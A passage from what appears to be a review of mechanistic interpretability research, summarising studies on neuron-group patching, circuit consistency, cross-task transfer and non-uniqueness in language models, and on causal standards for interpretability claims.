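For the second study, Yavuz wrote 20 questions that each need two facts, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba and then recall that Scar killed his father. Yavuz calls Simba the bridge and the sequence from film to Simba to Scar a chain. Other chains go from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris, or from Madrid to Spain to Spanish.

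The models got nearly all the single facts right but combined them correctly for only 11 or 12 of the 20 chains. Their typical mistake was to give the bridge, the intermediate answer, instead of the final one. Yavuz kept the chains that a model answered correctly with a margin of at least 1, which left 10 or 11 per model.

To try to produce the same mistake, Yavuz ran the model on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"), copied the activations of 12 neurons, and patched them into the two-step question. The margin is the model's score for "Scar" minus its score for "Simba". If patching lowers the margin from 4 to −2, it has removed 6, or 1.5 times the original margin. The answer flips from "Scar" to "Simba" whenever this ratio is above 1.

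| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flips after patching the group | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flips after patching 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect on the group's own chain | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
| Effect when the activations come from another two-step question | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Effect of the same neurons on other chains | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
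| Rank correlation with rephrasings | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The effects are medians, expressed as multiples of the original margin. When Yavuz let the models write out their answers, 26 of the 32 answers began with the bridge. Some of these were less clear-cut than the Simba case. For example, Qwen3-1.7B changed one answer from "England" to "Liverpool, England", which still contains the right country.

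Patching lowered the right answer's score by a median of 3.7 and raised the bridge's score by 4.1. When Yavuz zeroed a separate group of neurons selected for that purpose, the right answer's score fell further, by 5.4, but the bridge's rose by only 2.7. In Qwen3-1.7B, the bridge's score rose by only 0.5.

In the content-matched control, replacement activations from a different chain's two-step question removed about half as much of the margin as the activations meant to suggest the bridge. Unlike the capital-city group, these neurons clearly respond to what the question is about, but much of the effect seems to come from inserting activations for any wrong content. Yavuz therefore does not claim that the group encodes only the bridge. The estimates are also uncertain, with an interval from 0.02 to 1.40 for Qwen3-1.7B.

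### New wording and new chains

To test transfer to other chains, Yavuz kept the same 12 neurons but used activations from the new chain's own first step. For example, one could take the neurons selected for *The Lion King*, record their activations on a question about where the Eiffel Tower is, and patch those activations into the question about that country's capital. If the neurons held the intermediate answer for any subject, this should push the model's answer from "Paris" to "France". The typical effect on other chains was only 5–12% of the effect on the original chain.

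The correlations of 0.97 and 0.98 for rephrasings don't necessarily contradict that result, because they compare only how the subsets rank. They would be just as high if every effect were half as large on the new wording. Unrelated effects can also produce a high correlation. If the effects of single neurons simply add up, the 4,095 subset effects depend on only 12 numbers, and larger subsets tend to have larger effects. Two unrelated sets of 12 effects, each drawn uniformly between zero and some maximum, would then give a correlation of about 0.75. The groups do seem to transfer to new wording, but the evidence is weaker than thousands of matching subsets might suggest.

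The average across other chains may also hide some successful transfers. The chains about Madrid, Lisbon and Nairobi all first ask for the country of a capital city. If some neurons represent "the country in question", they should transfer among these three. On the seven chains that all three models could answer, the median effect on other chains was between 0.01 and 0.03. But only six of the 42 ordered pairs of those chains link Madrid, Lisbon and Nairobi, so the median would stay near zero even if the neurons transferred perfectly in all six. Results for these six pairs alone would help to distinguish neurons that represent a type of intermediate answer from neurons that represent one particular answer.

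The neuron group in the capital-city study transferred, although it carried no visible content. The groups in the two-step study did carry content but mostly failed to transfer. A search for important neurons can find either kind of group, depending on how it scores the neurons.

### How many of the twelve are needed?

Usually only a few neurons are needed to flip the answer. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B. Across all chains, the median was four in Qwen3-1.7B and two in each of the others. In eight of the 28 chains where the full group flipped the answer, one neuron was enough.

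In 17 of those 28 chains, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer. This happened in 3 of 10 chains for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. Yavuz identified these pairs from the margin and did not check that both subsets changed the written answer.

The original margin strongly affects whether a group of neurons looks like an indispensable unit. Suppose patching each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 3, patching any four neurons flips the answer, so the group contains three separate subsets that can each flip it. If the margin is 7, a flip takes eight neurons, and any two subsets of eight share at least four. The group looks much more like an indispensable unit in the second case, even though the neurons are equally interchangeable in both.

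Disjoint subsets were more common in chains with a small margin. They existed in 13 of the 15 chains with a margin below 4, compared with 4 of the 13 with a higher margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the exact figures are less reliable than the direction of the difference. Removing the same group could also flip the answer to one rephrasing and not another, even if it changed both margins by the same amount, because the rephrasings could start with different margins.

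The subset data are also relevant to the hedonic-games method's premise that many neurons are useful only in combination. In the two-step study, the effects of single neurons explained most of the variation in the subsets' effects (R² of 0.84 to 0.90), although the combined effect was typically about a fifth smaller than the sum of the individual effects. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs had a combined effect that differed from the sum by more than Yavuz's threshold, and no pair did in the capital-city study. But the selection favoured neurons that matter individually, so a pair that has a large effect only when combined would probably never have entered a group. The results therefore show that a group can matter without cooperation among its members, but they don't establish that cooperation is rare.

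These are pilot results by a single author, from small models and at most 11 chains per model. Each comparison with random neurons uses one random group per question. The intervals for transfer to other chains treat pairs that share a chain as independent, so they may be too narrow. Yavuz wrote down the definitions and decision rules before each step and lists the later changes, which makes it less likely that the main contrasts come from choosing a convenient analysis.

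### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani tested on a larger scale whether a group of neurons found on one task affects other tasks. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", choosing which of two names completes a sentence, answering multiple-choice questions about coloured objects in a passage, and two sets of multiple-choice science questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge). They used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

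They ran their main experiments with two kinds of unit. One was the single neuron. The other was the component, meaning an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block) or a whole MLP block. The procedure was the same for both:

1. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, score every unit and keep the top 10%. This is the circuit for that example.
2. Keep the units that appear in at least half of these circuits. This is the circuit for the task.
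3. Zero the task's circuit and measure accuracy on 200 other examples of the same task, and on the other five tasks.

Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. If an example's circuit has 100 units and 80 of them are in the task's circuit, the share is 80%. For specificity, let Δ<sub>A</sub><sup>B</sup> be the accuracy that task *A* loses when the researchers ablate task *B*'s circuit. The specificity gap is

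$$\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

For example, if removing addition's own circuit lowers performance on addition by 60 percentage points, and removing another task's circuit lowers it by an average of 25 points, the gap is 35 points. A gap of zero means that a task's own circuit is no more important to it than the other tasks' circuits are on average.

Li and Subramani scored the units with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. Both take the change in a unit's activation when the input is altered and multiply it by an estimate of how strongly the answer depends on that activation. They differ in how they estimate this dependence.

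| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Consistency, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Overlap between the two methods on the same task | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The consistency figures are medians over models and tasks, and overlap is measured with the Jaccard index. Component circuits are therefore consistent but hardly specific, while neuron circuits are specific but not consistent.

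In some of the models, the low specificity of component circuits is probably due more to the size of the components than to mechanisms that tasks share. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of which are MLP blocks, and an example's circuit contains 23 components. In the Gemma models, more than 93% of the components in the EAP-IG circuits were MLP blocks. Zeroing such a circuit therefore probably removes about 20 of the 26 MLP blocks, and it would be surprising if the model could still do any task after that.

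Llama-3.2-3B, where MLP blocks made up at most 41% of a circuit, is more informative. All six of its EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to whatever tokens mattered for the task. Li and Subramani take this as preliminary evidence that the model has general-purpose components, and suggest that reusing them could help it generalise.

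### The neurons that do recur

A consistency of 4% is far above chance. If each example's circuit were a random tenth of the neurons, almost no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 circuits. An example's circuit contains roughly 23,000 to 35,000 neurons, so at 4% it shares around 1,000 of them with the task's circuit.

On the 200 examples that weren't used to find the neurons, zeroing the task's circuit lowered accuracy by about 51 points more than zeroing the same number of random neurons, with drops measured as a percentage of the model's original accuracy. Li and Subramani present this as evidence that the circuit is necessary, but it also shows that the same intervention works on new questions without choosing new neurons. Zeroing these neurons lowered accuracy by a similar amount on new questions of the same kind and by much less on other tasks.

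There are two exceptions. Zeroing the neurons for the name-completion task left its accuracy unchanged, probably because the models rely mainly on attention heads for it. The known circuit for that task in GPT-2 small consists only of attention heads. Zeroing the logic circuits also had little effect, but some of the models were barely better than chance on the logic task, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

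The recurring neurons are unlikely to be constant signals like the ones in the capital-city study, because the scoring methods, like the patching formula, give a score of zero to any neuron with the same activation on the ordinary and the altered input. The researchers also repeated the ablations, replacing activations with their averages on the altered inputs of the task under test instead of with zeros. For neuron circuits, the resulting damage correlated with the damage from zeroing at 0.86 for EAP-IG and 0.80 for RelP.

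The average is less strict than Yavuz's control. Li and Subramani calculated it separately for each token position, counting from the start of the prompt. The last token falls at different positions in prompts of different lengths, so a signal that is always 3 at the last token and 0 elsewhere would be averaged with zeros from other prompts. Ablation could then remove this constant signal. This matters most for the science questions, which vary in length, and least for two-digit addition.

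The altered inputs also determine which neurons the search can find. For addition, Li and Subramani used another addition problem as the altered input. For the three multiple-choice tasks, they only reordered the options so that the right answer had a different letter. Neurons that hold a scientific fact would often have similar activations in both orders and so score low. The ARC circuits may therefore have more to do with locating the right option than with science, although Li and Subramani do not discuss this.

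Overlap between neuron circuits was close to zero for nearly every pair of tasks except ARC Easy and ARC Challenge. The questions about coloured objects shared few neurons with ARC, which suggests that models don't use the same neurons to locate an option in every task. This counts somewhat against the idea that Vaddi and Vaddi's hallucination readouts transferred between law and science because of shared neurons for lettered options, but their readouts came from different models and a different search.

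### What the trade-off means for a general and specific group

A neuron group that is supposed to predict or control one behaviour in many domains has to meet both of Li and Subramani's criteria. It should matter whenever the model performs the task, whatever the subject, and matter much less when the model does something else. Large components meet the first criterion partly because much of the model's other behaviour also depends on them. Small units meet the second, but most of the neurons that contribute to an answer change from one question to the next.

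The recurring neurons come closest to meeting both, but their coverage is low. About 96% of the neurons that the search credits for a typical answer lie outside the task's circuit. Switching off the recurring neurons may be a reasonable way to disable a whole ability, but it is less promising for changing particular answers, because the information that distinguishes one question from another may lie mostly in the neurons that differ. This is consistent with Yavuz's two-step questions, where the neurons that could turn "Scar" into "Simba" did little on other chains.

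How much of a task the recurring neurons cover also depends on an arbitrary threshold. If a neuron must appear in 75% of the examples' circuits instead of 50%, consistency falls below 2%, and at 85% it is effectively zero. The damage from zeroing the circuit also falls, from about 51 points more than zeroing random neurons causes to between 5 and 19 points more. Most of the effect must therefore come from neurons that take part in many examples but far from all. Li and Subramani suggest that it may be better to describe a circuit as a fuzzy set whose membership varies with the input.

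Li and Subramani also tried sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons in one model, Gemma-2-2B, and the trade-off remained. The feature circuits were only slightly more consistent than neuron circuits and about equally specific, with gaps of 28.3% and 29.7% of the original accuracy. This fits Arora and colleagues' finding that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features.

The neurons found also depend on the search method. For the same task in the same model, EAP-IG and RelP produced neuron circuits with an overlap of just 0.16, yet both sets were specific to their tasks. As in Yavuz's smaller experiments, different groups can evidently pass the same test, so passing it does not show that a group is the only one for the task. This also makes it harder to tell whether finding a different group on another task reflects a different mechanism.

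None of the six tasks appears in two clearly different domains. The two science sets come closest, and their neuron circuits overlap, but both sets come from the same benchmark and use the same format. The experiments therefore show that a neuron group can be specific to a task and still matter on new examples of it. They don't show whether the same neurons would matter if the addition problems were written as stories or the science questions were replaced with law questions. Chowdhury and colleagues never tested the hedonic-games coalitions across tasks, so it is also unknown whether those are specific to a task.

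## If each task yields a different group, does the model use a different mechanism?

Li and Subramani found little overlap between the neuron circuits for different tasks, which might mean that the model solves each task with a different mechanism, or series of internal steps. But their two search methods also gave different results for a single task, so it helps to ask separately how many parts two groups share and whether one group can do the other's job.

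Most research on this question compares circuits made of edges rather than groups of neurons. An edge is a connection that carries one component's output to a later component. The results may not apply to neurons, because two tasks could use the same edge from an MLP block but depend on different neurons inside it. But the reasoning about overlap is the same for edges and neurons.

### Overlap and transfer

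For two circuits *A* and *B*, the Jaccard index compares their sets of edges:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 60, they have 140 distinct edges in total and the index is 60/140, or 0.43. Two circuits can therefore share most of their edges and still have an index below one half. The index also depends on the circuits' relative sizes. If *A* has 40 edges and *B* contains all of them plus 60 others, the index is only 0.40. Chance overlap is usually very low. Two random circuits that each contain 5% of a model's edges would have an index of about 0.03.

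Functional transfer ignores membership and measures what a circuit can do. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, run the model with only circuit *A* intact on *B*'s data, and compare its faithfulness *f* with that of *B*'s own circuit:

$$\Delta_{A\to B}=f(C_B,D_B)-f(C_A,D_B)$$

If *B*'s circuit has a faithfulness of 0.90 on *B*'s data and *A*'s circuit has 0.85, the shortfall is 0.05. They count this as a failure only if it exceeds the variation from resampling the test examples. The test has to be run in both directions, because *A*'s circuit may work on *B*'s data even when *B*'s circuit doesn't work on *A*'s.

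Overlap and transfer can give opposite results. If searches on two datasets keep entirely different but interchangeable edges, the overlap is zero but transfer is perfect. Two circuits of 100 edges might instead share 95, for an overlap index of 0.90, and still fail to transfer because the other five carry information that only one task requires.

### Several circuits for one task

Rai and colleagues suspected that a single task can involve several mechanisms and that standard searches hide this. They began by mixing addition with a clearly different task, entity binding, where the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in one of them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, which is worse than ablating everything. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition.

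A search on an equal mixture of the two tasks returned one circuit, with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its edges, 28% belonged to both of the original circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit and 55% only to the entity-binding circuit. The search had combined two mechanisms into one circuit, and this was not apparent from the circuit's high faithfulness.

They then created 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, syntax or domain of the prompts but not what the model had to compute. In the name-completion task, for example, they added a third person or replaced the names with single letters. They searched for a group on each variant separately and tested 136 pairs of variants across three models.

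| | Transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |
| Median overlap | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Rai and colleagues conclude that different examples of one task can rely on different mechanisms. Their strongest evidence is the seven pairs that fail to transfer in both directions. For the 86 pairs that transfer in only one direction, they say one mechanism may include the other, or the two may be distinct but partly overlap. Across both directions, 172 of the 272 transfers succeed, or 63%. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task.

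Overlap predicted transfer poorly. Pairs that transferred in both directions had no more overlap than pairs that transferred in one. Pairs that failed in both directions had less, with an index of 0.45. Since every circuit contained the top 5% of edges, this means they still shared about 62% of their edges, compared with about 70% for pairs that transferred in both directions.

Overlap was more informative when the researchers changed one feature step by step. In Qwen2.5-7B, they asked about objects at different positions in the list. Circuits for neighbouring positions overlapped by 0.60 to 0.76, and those for the first and eighth positions by 0.41. The circuit for the first position had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. This looks more like a gradual shift than a switch between two separate mechanisms.

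As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose clustering examples by which edges matter most to each answer, then searching for circuits separately in each cluster. For the seven pairs that failed both ways, the clusters largely separated the two variants, although the algorithm had no labels for individual examples. In four of the seven, circuits from different clusters were clearly faithful to different variants, and a fifth showed a weaker pattern. Random clusters produced such a pattern in two. For the 129 one-way pairs, however, the clusters were not consistently more informative than random ones, so the evidence for separate mechanisms is much weaker than for the seven.

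### One copying rule, many circuits

A search can also return different circuits when the mechanism stays the same. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. The model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and has to produce the target. The rule is the same whatever the words are.

They drew the words from four frequency bands, based on counts in the training data, and used a mixture of all four as a fifth condition. They searched for a circuit three times in each condition, with fresh samples each time, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their search method, ACDC, goes through the edges one at a time and removes those that have too little effect on the output.

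In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.37, while circuits from repeated searches within the same band had an overlap of only 0.39. This gap was statistically reliable in all five models but never larger than 0.03. Nearly all of the apparent difference between bands therefore also appeared when the band stayed the same, so the low overlap is weak evidence that the model processes rare and common words differently.

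The circuits also worked on each other's data. In the largest model, they averaged 88% accuracy on the band where the search had found them and 86% on other bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues then isolated a core of edges that appeared in all five conditions. The core alone recovered between 14% and 71% of the full circuit's accuracy, and it recovered the least in the largest model. Including every edge that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in all but the smallest model.

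They also added a band's other edges to the core and compared the gain in accuracy on that band with the gain on the other bands. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the band's words and by 0.733 on words from the other bands, so 97% of the effect transferred. The smallest model had the lowest transfer, at 81%. Adding the same number of random edges had little effect.

Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the added edges as specific to one band. But in all five models, the gain on the band's own words equals the entire gap between the core and the full circuit, so the test probably added every edge outside the core, including those that several bands share. If so, the 81–97% shows that whole circuits transfer, which still supports the main conclusion, but not that edges unique to rare words help with common ones.

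Transfer was uneven, however. In the largest model, circuits for the two rarer bands had an accuracy of 92% on the two more common bands, but circuits for the common bands had only 72% on the rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the others, so one-way transfer can occur without two mechanisms. Differences in size can't explain the one-way pairs in Rai and colleagues' study, because all circuits there contained the same share of edges. One circuit could still include more of what both variants need, though.

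Patching the full model gave further evidence for a shared mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the running sum at the end of one prompt and inserted it at the end of another. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted sum at least 94% of the time, and whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference. Later layers evidently use the sum the same way for rare and common words.

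To check that these tests could detect real differences, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after another it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Ablation confirmed in six models that copying depended on the attention heads and answering from the table depended on the MLP blocks. Circuits from repeated searches for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for different rules. Edges added for one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms at least when they are this distinct, but mechanisms in a large pretrained model may be harder to separate.

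The researchers also found that a loose test can make transfer look better than it is. Many studies keep all of a selected component's outgoing connections intact, not just the selected edges. This restores connections that an incomplete circuit lacks, so the circuit can appear to transfer. In the largest Pythia model, it raised the shared core's accuracy by 85 percentage points.

A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results, with 94–99% of the effect transferring between bands. But Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment tests whether the model uses different neurons inside the same component for rare and common words.

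### Changing the sentences, the answers or both

The frequency bands changed the words in the prompts but not their structure. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, made larger changes to a task about living and non-living things. The model has to continue a passive sentence with a suitable kind of noun, such as a person after "The bridge was inspected by the" or something inanimate after "The bridge was flooded by the".

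They found a circuit in each of four models and tested it unchanged in three new settings. The first used new sentences from BLiMP, a grammar benchmark. The second replaced the common nouns in the answers with names but otherwise kept the original sentences almost unchanged. The third combined both changes. The table gives the circuits' accuracy, with the full models' accuracy in the third setting for comparison.

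| | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sentences | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| New answers | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Both changes | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Both changes, full model | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The circuits mostly still worked after one change but not after both. Qwen's circuit was the exception, as it failed when only the sentences were new. It contained only 1.7% of the model's edges, compared with 7–13% for the other circuits, and Punzo and colleagues suggest that its small size made it more sensitive to changes in the data.

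They conclude that the circuits capture part of how the models process animacy and that other parts handle the rest. That is plausible, but some of the failures may have a simpler cause. In their BLiMP example, the right continuation is a person. If this is true of all the BLiMP sentences, a uniform shift in the circuit's preference towards inanimate words would make nearly every answer wrong. GPT-2's drop in accuracy from 95% to 5% looks like the result of such a shift. The circuit might still respond correctly to differences between sentences, but accuracy on these sentences would not show it.

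Punzo and colleagues list faithfulness values of 0.86 to 0.92 for the setting where accuracy collapses, but in all four models these are identical to the values for new sentences alone. Their formula also requires matched pairs of sentences, which BLiMP does not provide for this task. The values were probably carried over from the original data, in which case they don't measure transfer and can't show whether the model uses a different mechanism.

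Overlap can be compared in the setting with new answers, where a new search found circuits that overlapped with the originals by about 0.4 to 0.7. Repeated searches on the original task gave an overlap of 0.8 to 1.0, so changing the answers altered the circuits more than repeating the search did. Still, the change seems to have been partial, because the original circuits answered 69–89% of the changed examples correctly, compared with 92–96% for the new circuits.

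### Why many circuits can pass the same test

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions determine its parameters uniquely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to explanations of neural networks. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen criteria.

Researchers tested this on networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute XOR in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or it could check for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and combine the results.

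Méloux and colleagues found that uniqueness failed in every way they tested. Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. When they started from a proposed algorithm instead, interventions supported more than one algorithm, and the same algorithm matched several places in the network. They point out that uniqueness may not be necessary. One could require only that an explanation predicts the behaviour or lets people change it. By that standard, a group of neurons could be useful for monitoring even if other groups work equally well.

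Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, similarly found that different circuits in GPT-2 can do the same task. They searched for circuits that could complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with everything outside the circuit set to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, about 4% of all the edges in either circuit, yet both gave the right answer every time. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges.

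Chen and colleagues also found different circuits without the penalty. When they ran 20 searches from different random starting points, 6,560 edges appeared in at least one circuit and only 20 appeared in all of them. This comparison exaggerates the disagreement, because an edge that a search finds 90% of the time has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20 circuits. Random circuits of the same size would have covered about 15,000 edges, so the searches did favour some edges. Even so, each edge they found appeared in only three of the 20 circuits on average.

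They explain non-uniqueness with a counting argument. If each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to the output, many different subsets will have nearly the same total. Suppose there are 30 edges, each adding between 0 and 1. They form about a billion subsets, with totals between 0 and 30. Dividing that range into steps of 0.001 gives about 36,000 subsets per step on average. The totals don't have to match closely, because the answer stays the same as long as the right word scores highest. The same argument applies to neurons whose effects mostly add up, and it fits Yavuz's finding that separate subsets of one neuron group could each flip an answer.

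Chen and colleagues go further and argue that the alternative circuits are all present and active when the model runs normally. Their evidence is weaker here, because a circuit can solve a task alone in a way that the intact model hardly uses. One of their circuits has only three edges, running from the input to the first MLP block, then to an attention head, then to the output. It chooses the right name 87% of the time. The head receives no information about which words to attend to, so it probably attends to all the earlier words about equally. In the example sentence, "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so lowering a name's score each time it occurs would be enough to favour "Mary". If the circuit works this way, it uses a counting shortcut that the full model may not rely on.

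The criterion for success also affects how many circuits pass. With a method called Edge Pruning, circuits that only had to favour the right answer overlapped by as little as 0.06 between runs. When they had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap was 0.34. So some of the variety among circuits probably comes from requiring them to reproduce only a small part of the model's behaviour.

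### Do different methods select the same neurons?

The results of a search also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the task. ACDC normally goes through the attention heads within a layer in numerical order, although the numbers are arbitrary. When Chen and colleagues changed this order, the resulting name-completion circuits averaged 353 edges but shared only 174.

Circuits found by different methods can differ even more. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared ACDC with EAP-IG, one of the scoring methods that Li and Subramani used, on the same models and conditions. The circuits' overlap was 0.60 in the smallest model and 0.28 in the largest. Some of the difference arose because EAP-IG had not found a working circuit. When the circuits were the same size, EAP-IG's had an accuracy of 2–24%, compared with 42–96% for ACDC's.

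Li and Subramani found an overlap of 0.16 between the neurons selected by EAP-IG and RelP, which is low but well above chance. Their definition of a task circuit implies that a typical circuit contained less than 1% of the model's neurons, so two random sets of that size would overlap by less than 0.01. The two methods therefore agree on some neurons, but that may be partly because they use similar formulas.

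Other methods group neurons that are active together, without testing whether those neurons affect the answer. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares six such methods on the same Qwen2.5 models. The paper's own method divides neurons and text samples into modules that pair, for example, coding neurons with coding samples. Its objective multiplies the average activation within modules by a measure of how evenly sized the modules are. With ten modules in the 7B model, it scored 25.2, compared with 16.9 for the best alternative and 13.1 for k-means.

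As with the PAS coalitions, a method unsurprisingly does best on the quantity it was designed to maximise. The scores differ, so the methods must have produced different groupings, but the scores don't show how many neurons the methods would group in the same way. Even very low agreement with a method based on ablation would not be a contradiction, since neurons can be active together without affecting the same answer.

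### When low overlap is evidence of a different mechanism

Low overlap between tasks helps show whether the model uses different mechanisms only when it is clearly below the overlap between repeated searches on the same data. The two-rule networks clearly meet this condition, and the frequency bands barely do. This baseline has to come from the same method and task, because repeated searches gave much more similar results in the animacy study than most did in the copying study.

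Even a clear difference in overlap could arise because the search selected different parts from several interchangeable ones. A different mechanism is the more likely explanation if each circuit fails on the other's data while the full model succeeds on both. The two-rule networks and Rai and colleagues' seven pairs also meet this condition, but ablation has directly confirmed a different mechanism only in the networks.

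If two circuits overlap little but each works on the other's task, redundancy or an unstable search is a more likely explanation than different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish between an unstable search, several small circuits that can each reproduce the same behaviour, and a model that actually contains several independent pathways. They say their evidence directly supports the first two but not the third, and that testing the third would require deliberately ablating several circuits. If the model has two such pathways, removing either one alone should change little, while removing both should destroy the behaviour.

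High overlap doesn't prove the mechanism is the same, either. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues in which an attention head had the same general role for different prompt templates but carried different signals.

The hedonic-games method can also be unstable because it assigns every neuron to exactly one coalition. If several neurons are interchangeable, small changes in their pair scores could move them to different coalitions. Running the method on biomedical questions might then produce different coalitions even if the model processed those questions exactly as it does web searches. Comparing the coalitions from Chowdhury and colleagues' three random seeds would give a first baseline for judging such a change.

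## What would successful transfer show about the neurons?

Suppose a neuron group found on web searches also passes its tests on biomedical questions. One could draw any of four conclusions, each stronger than the one before. The first is that the group is a stable predictor of the model's output. The second is that it makes the same causal contribution in both domains, and the third is that it carries the same content in both. The fourth is that the group is a real unit of the model rather than one of many equally good groupings.

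Researchers often word their findings more strongly than their evidence allows. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as going beyond what the method had established. They gave verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" a fixed causal meaning, but some researchers may have meant something weaker.

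Their standard is a ladder of three kinds of question, taken from Judea Pearl's work on causality. The first is whether A and B occur together (association), the second is whether changing A changes B (intervention), and the third is what would have happened on one particular input (counterfactual). Evidence for one level does not support a claim at the next. For example, if a layer's activations predict whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal can be read from that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they have an effect under the tested conditions. Neither result establishes that the layer contains *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompts.

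### A stable predictor

A neuron group is a stable predictor if a frozen readout from it remains accurate in the new domain, whatever the reason for that accuracy. For example, a readout that relies on passage length is still a stable predictor if longer passages are more relevant in both domains.

The main alternative explanation is luck, especially if researchers test many groups and report the best one. If they test 500 unrelated groups that carry no information on 43 queries, with one score per query, the best group will usually correlate above 0.4 with the scores by chance. Choosing one group on the discovery data and testing only that group avoids the problem. Joshi and colleagues point out that any field that tests many hypotheses on high-dimensional data faces this risk, and that structure no better than a random baseline can score well on interpretability metrics.

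Even a real success in two domains is limited evidence about a third. If relevant passages are short in the third domain, the length-based readout will fail.

### Invariant causal prediction

A predictor is more likely to remain stable if it is a cause of the outcome. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) used stability as evidence about causes. If a set of variables consists of exactly the direct causes of an outcome, its relation to the outcome stays the same when other variables change. If a variable is only correlated with the outcome, that relation may change.

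For example, let a model's output be

$$Y = 2C + N$$

where *C* is the activity of one neuron group and *N* is noise, meaning everything else that affects the output. *C* and *N* are independent and each has a variance of 1, so *Y* has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5. A second group, *P*, copies *Y* with some error, but nothing in the model uses *P*. (A real neuron can't read the final output, but it can receive the same signals, as the echo neuron did.) The copying error has a variance of 1 on web searches and 5 on biomedical questions. If *v* is that variance, the slope of the best line for predicting *Y* from *P* is

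$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,P)}{\mathrm{Var}(P)}=\frac{5}{5+v}$$

| | Web searches | Biomedical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of *Y* on *C* | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| R² when predicting from *C* | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Slope of *Y* on *P* | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| R² when predicting from *P*, refitted | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| R² when predicting from *P*, frozen readout | 0.83 | 0.28 |

On web searches alone, *P* is the slightly better predictor, so picking the most predictive group would mean picking the one that has no effect. Testing on the second domain shows the difference between the groups.

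The method of Peters and colleagues tests every possible set of predictors, including the empty set, and discards any set whose relation to the outcome differs between domains. It identifies a variable as a cause only if the variable is in every remaining set. At a 5% significance level, the chance of wrongly identifying any variable as a cause is at most 5% if the method's assumptions hold.

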